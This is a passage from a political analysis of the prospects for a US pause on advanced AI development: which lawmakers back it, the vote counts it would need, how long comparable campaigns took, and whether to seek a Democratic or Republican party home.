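The party's leaders have promised to act on AI, but their plans do not include a pause. Their agenda for the first 100 days focuses on the cost of living and oversight of the Trump administration. They want early votes to reverse cuts to Medicaid and restore tax credits for health insurance. NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reports that Schumer's own priorities are affordability and government accountability. On AI, he has promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centers.

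Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, has shifted somewhat since his noncommittal answer in December 2025. In September he called on lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). That commits him to acting soon, but not to any particular bill.

Other Democrats have been more specific:

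- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory reports of incidents.
- Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill to have independent experts test leading models, and another that would make developers liable when their systems cause certain kinds of harm.
- Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".
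- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has called for an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

Cantwell's audits would delay a dangerous model's release but, unlike a pause, would not stop companies from training it. El-Sayed's agency comes closer to a pause, since the Sanders-Casar bill would make its pause last until such an agency was ready. But an agency can also operate without a pause.

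Only a few members have asked for the pause itself. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the top of the party's agenda "needs to be a pause on advanced AI development", along with regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, the chair of the Progressive Caucus, shared her post with the word "Yes!" Both were still urging their leaders to take up the cause.

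The Senate leadership election gives a rough idea of the progressives' strength. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer with a platform that included limits on data centers and AI, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. He had Sanders's support and lost 38 to 12. AI was a small part of the contest, and Van Hollen said he and Schumer largely agreed about the first hundred days. Still, the result doesn't oblige Schumer to offer the progressives more, as a close race might have.

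By the five signs described earlier, the pause still has only sponsors. If leaders did adopt it, they could give it several hearings and a House vote in 2027. They would have to take that time from other issues, and they have much stronger reasons to spend it on healthcare. When Curry and Lee tracked leaders' priorities under divided government, only 15% became laws with most of what the majority wanted. A pause would start with worse odds because the president opposes its central demand.

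### Whether to seek a party home

The debate over party adoption is mostly about AI regulation in general, but the same arguments apply to a pause. Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and wants the House majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. On this view, the public is turning against the industry, and a party that commits early will be trusted later. If so, a pause campaign would be foolish to turn down the one party whose members are asking for a pause.

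Ed Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation is much more likely than people assume. He was talking about regulation rather than a pause, but after a serious accident legislators would look for an existing bill, and a party that had held hearings on a pause would have one ready. Germany closed its nuclear plants so quickly after Fukushima partly because it already had an earlier law and a party committed to closing them.

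Jesse Hunt, spokesman for Leading the Future, argues that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that anyone serious about it should seek a broad coalition. His group wants light regulation and would welcome compromise from its opponents, but he is right about the votes unless Democrats change the filibuster. The National Law Review likewise predicts that bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports, have the best chance.

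Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who leads Public First together with the Republican Chris Stewart, wants to keep both parties as possible allies. He told Politico that AI safety will be a test for politicians of both parties in 2028. If he is right, a movement that joined the Democrats in 2027 would lose the chance to make Republican candidates compete for its supporters. But Carson wants safeguards, which Republicans can support without asking any company to stop developing AI. A pause is a much bigger demand, and few Republicans may be willing to compete for the people who support it.

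The disagreement is mainly about how many Republican votes a pause could get without a party home. If it could get hardly any, the cause has little to lose by joining the Democrats, but if an AI accident could bring in a dozen Republican senators, making the pause a test of party loyalty beforehand would be a mistake. Mark Hatfield, a Republican, helped lead the nuclear freeze campaign from 1982, and ten years later he helped pass the testing moratorium. A pause campaign could look for someone like him before it asks Democratic leaders for a commitment. Josh Hawley has sponsored strict AI bills and might be worth asking, although he has not supported a halt.

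### Time and other countries

After a party adopted the cause, it took about eight years to halt nuclear testing, almost sixteen to pass Germany's first nuclear exit law and 42 to overrule *Roe*. If Democrats adopted an AI pause in 2027, the same delays would mean the pause began in 2035, 2043 or 2069. These dates are not forecasts, and New Zealand's Labour Party banned nuclear ships within three years of taking office. But an American party can't do much before 2029 without Trump's support, and after that it will probably still need 60 senators.

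Delay is worse for a pause than for most demands. Unions that win a better labor law after thirty years can still use it. A pause is supposed to come before companies build systems that nobody can control, and it may be worthless afterwards. Supporters who expect such systems by 2030 should value a party home mainly for what it can do in the first two or three years, such as hold hearings, and for having a bill ready in an emergency. Those who expect them decades from now have more reason to build an alliance.

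The other difficulty is that an American pause would not stop anyone abroad. Landes notes that without a parallel international agreement, a pause could give up ground to rivals and leave the danger unchanged. It would delay the most advanced systems everywhere for some time if American companies are well ahead, but very little if Chinese companies are close behind.

Congress can't negotiate such an agreement, so the cause needs a president who wants one. A treaty also needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 voted, a Democratic president with 56 Democratic senators would still need eleven Republicans. A president can instead make an agreement without the Senate's consent, but the next president can withdraw from it. Barack Obama joined the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement that way, and Trump withdrew from both. China would have good reason to doubt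 a promise that only one American party supported. A Democratic party home could therefore be a disadvantage for the international half of the demand.

### If Republicans adopted the pause

Republican adoption would remove the main obstacle, as long as it included Trump. He could sign the bill and negotiate with China, and Republican senators would have less reason to reject a treaty from their own president. If all 44 of them voted for a pause, 16 Democrats would be enough to end debate. In the House, 173 Republicans would need 45 Democrats for a majority. Democratic leaders would still decide whether the bill came to a vote, but they would find it hard to block one that some of their own members had asked for.

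Persuading the Republican Party to adopt a pause would be difficult. Trump has made rapid AI development part of his program, and the investors who oppose regulation are among the party's largest donors, so backing a pause would cost it donations from the start. Republican voters are less hostile, since about half of them worry about AI, and some Republicans in the states have noticed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. State regulation falls far short of a national pause. But Republicans will choose a new presidential nominee in 2028, and a candidate who wanted to differ from Trump on AI would find many Republican voters willing to listen.
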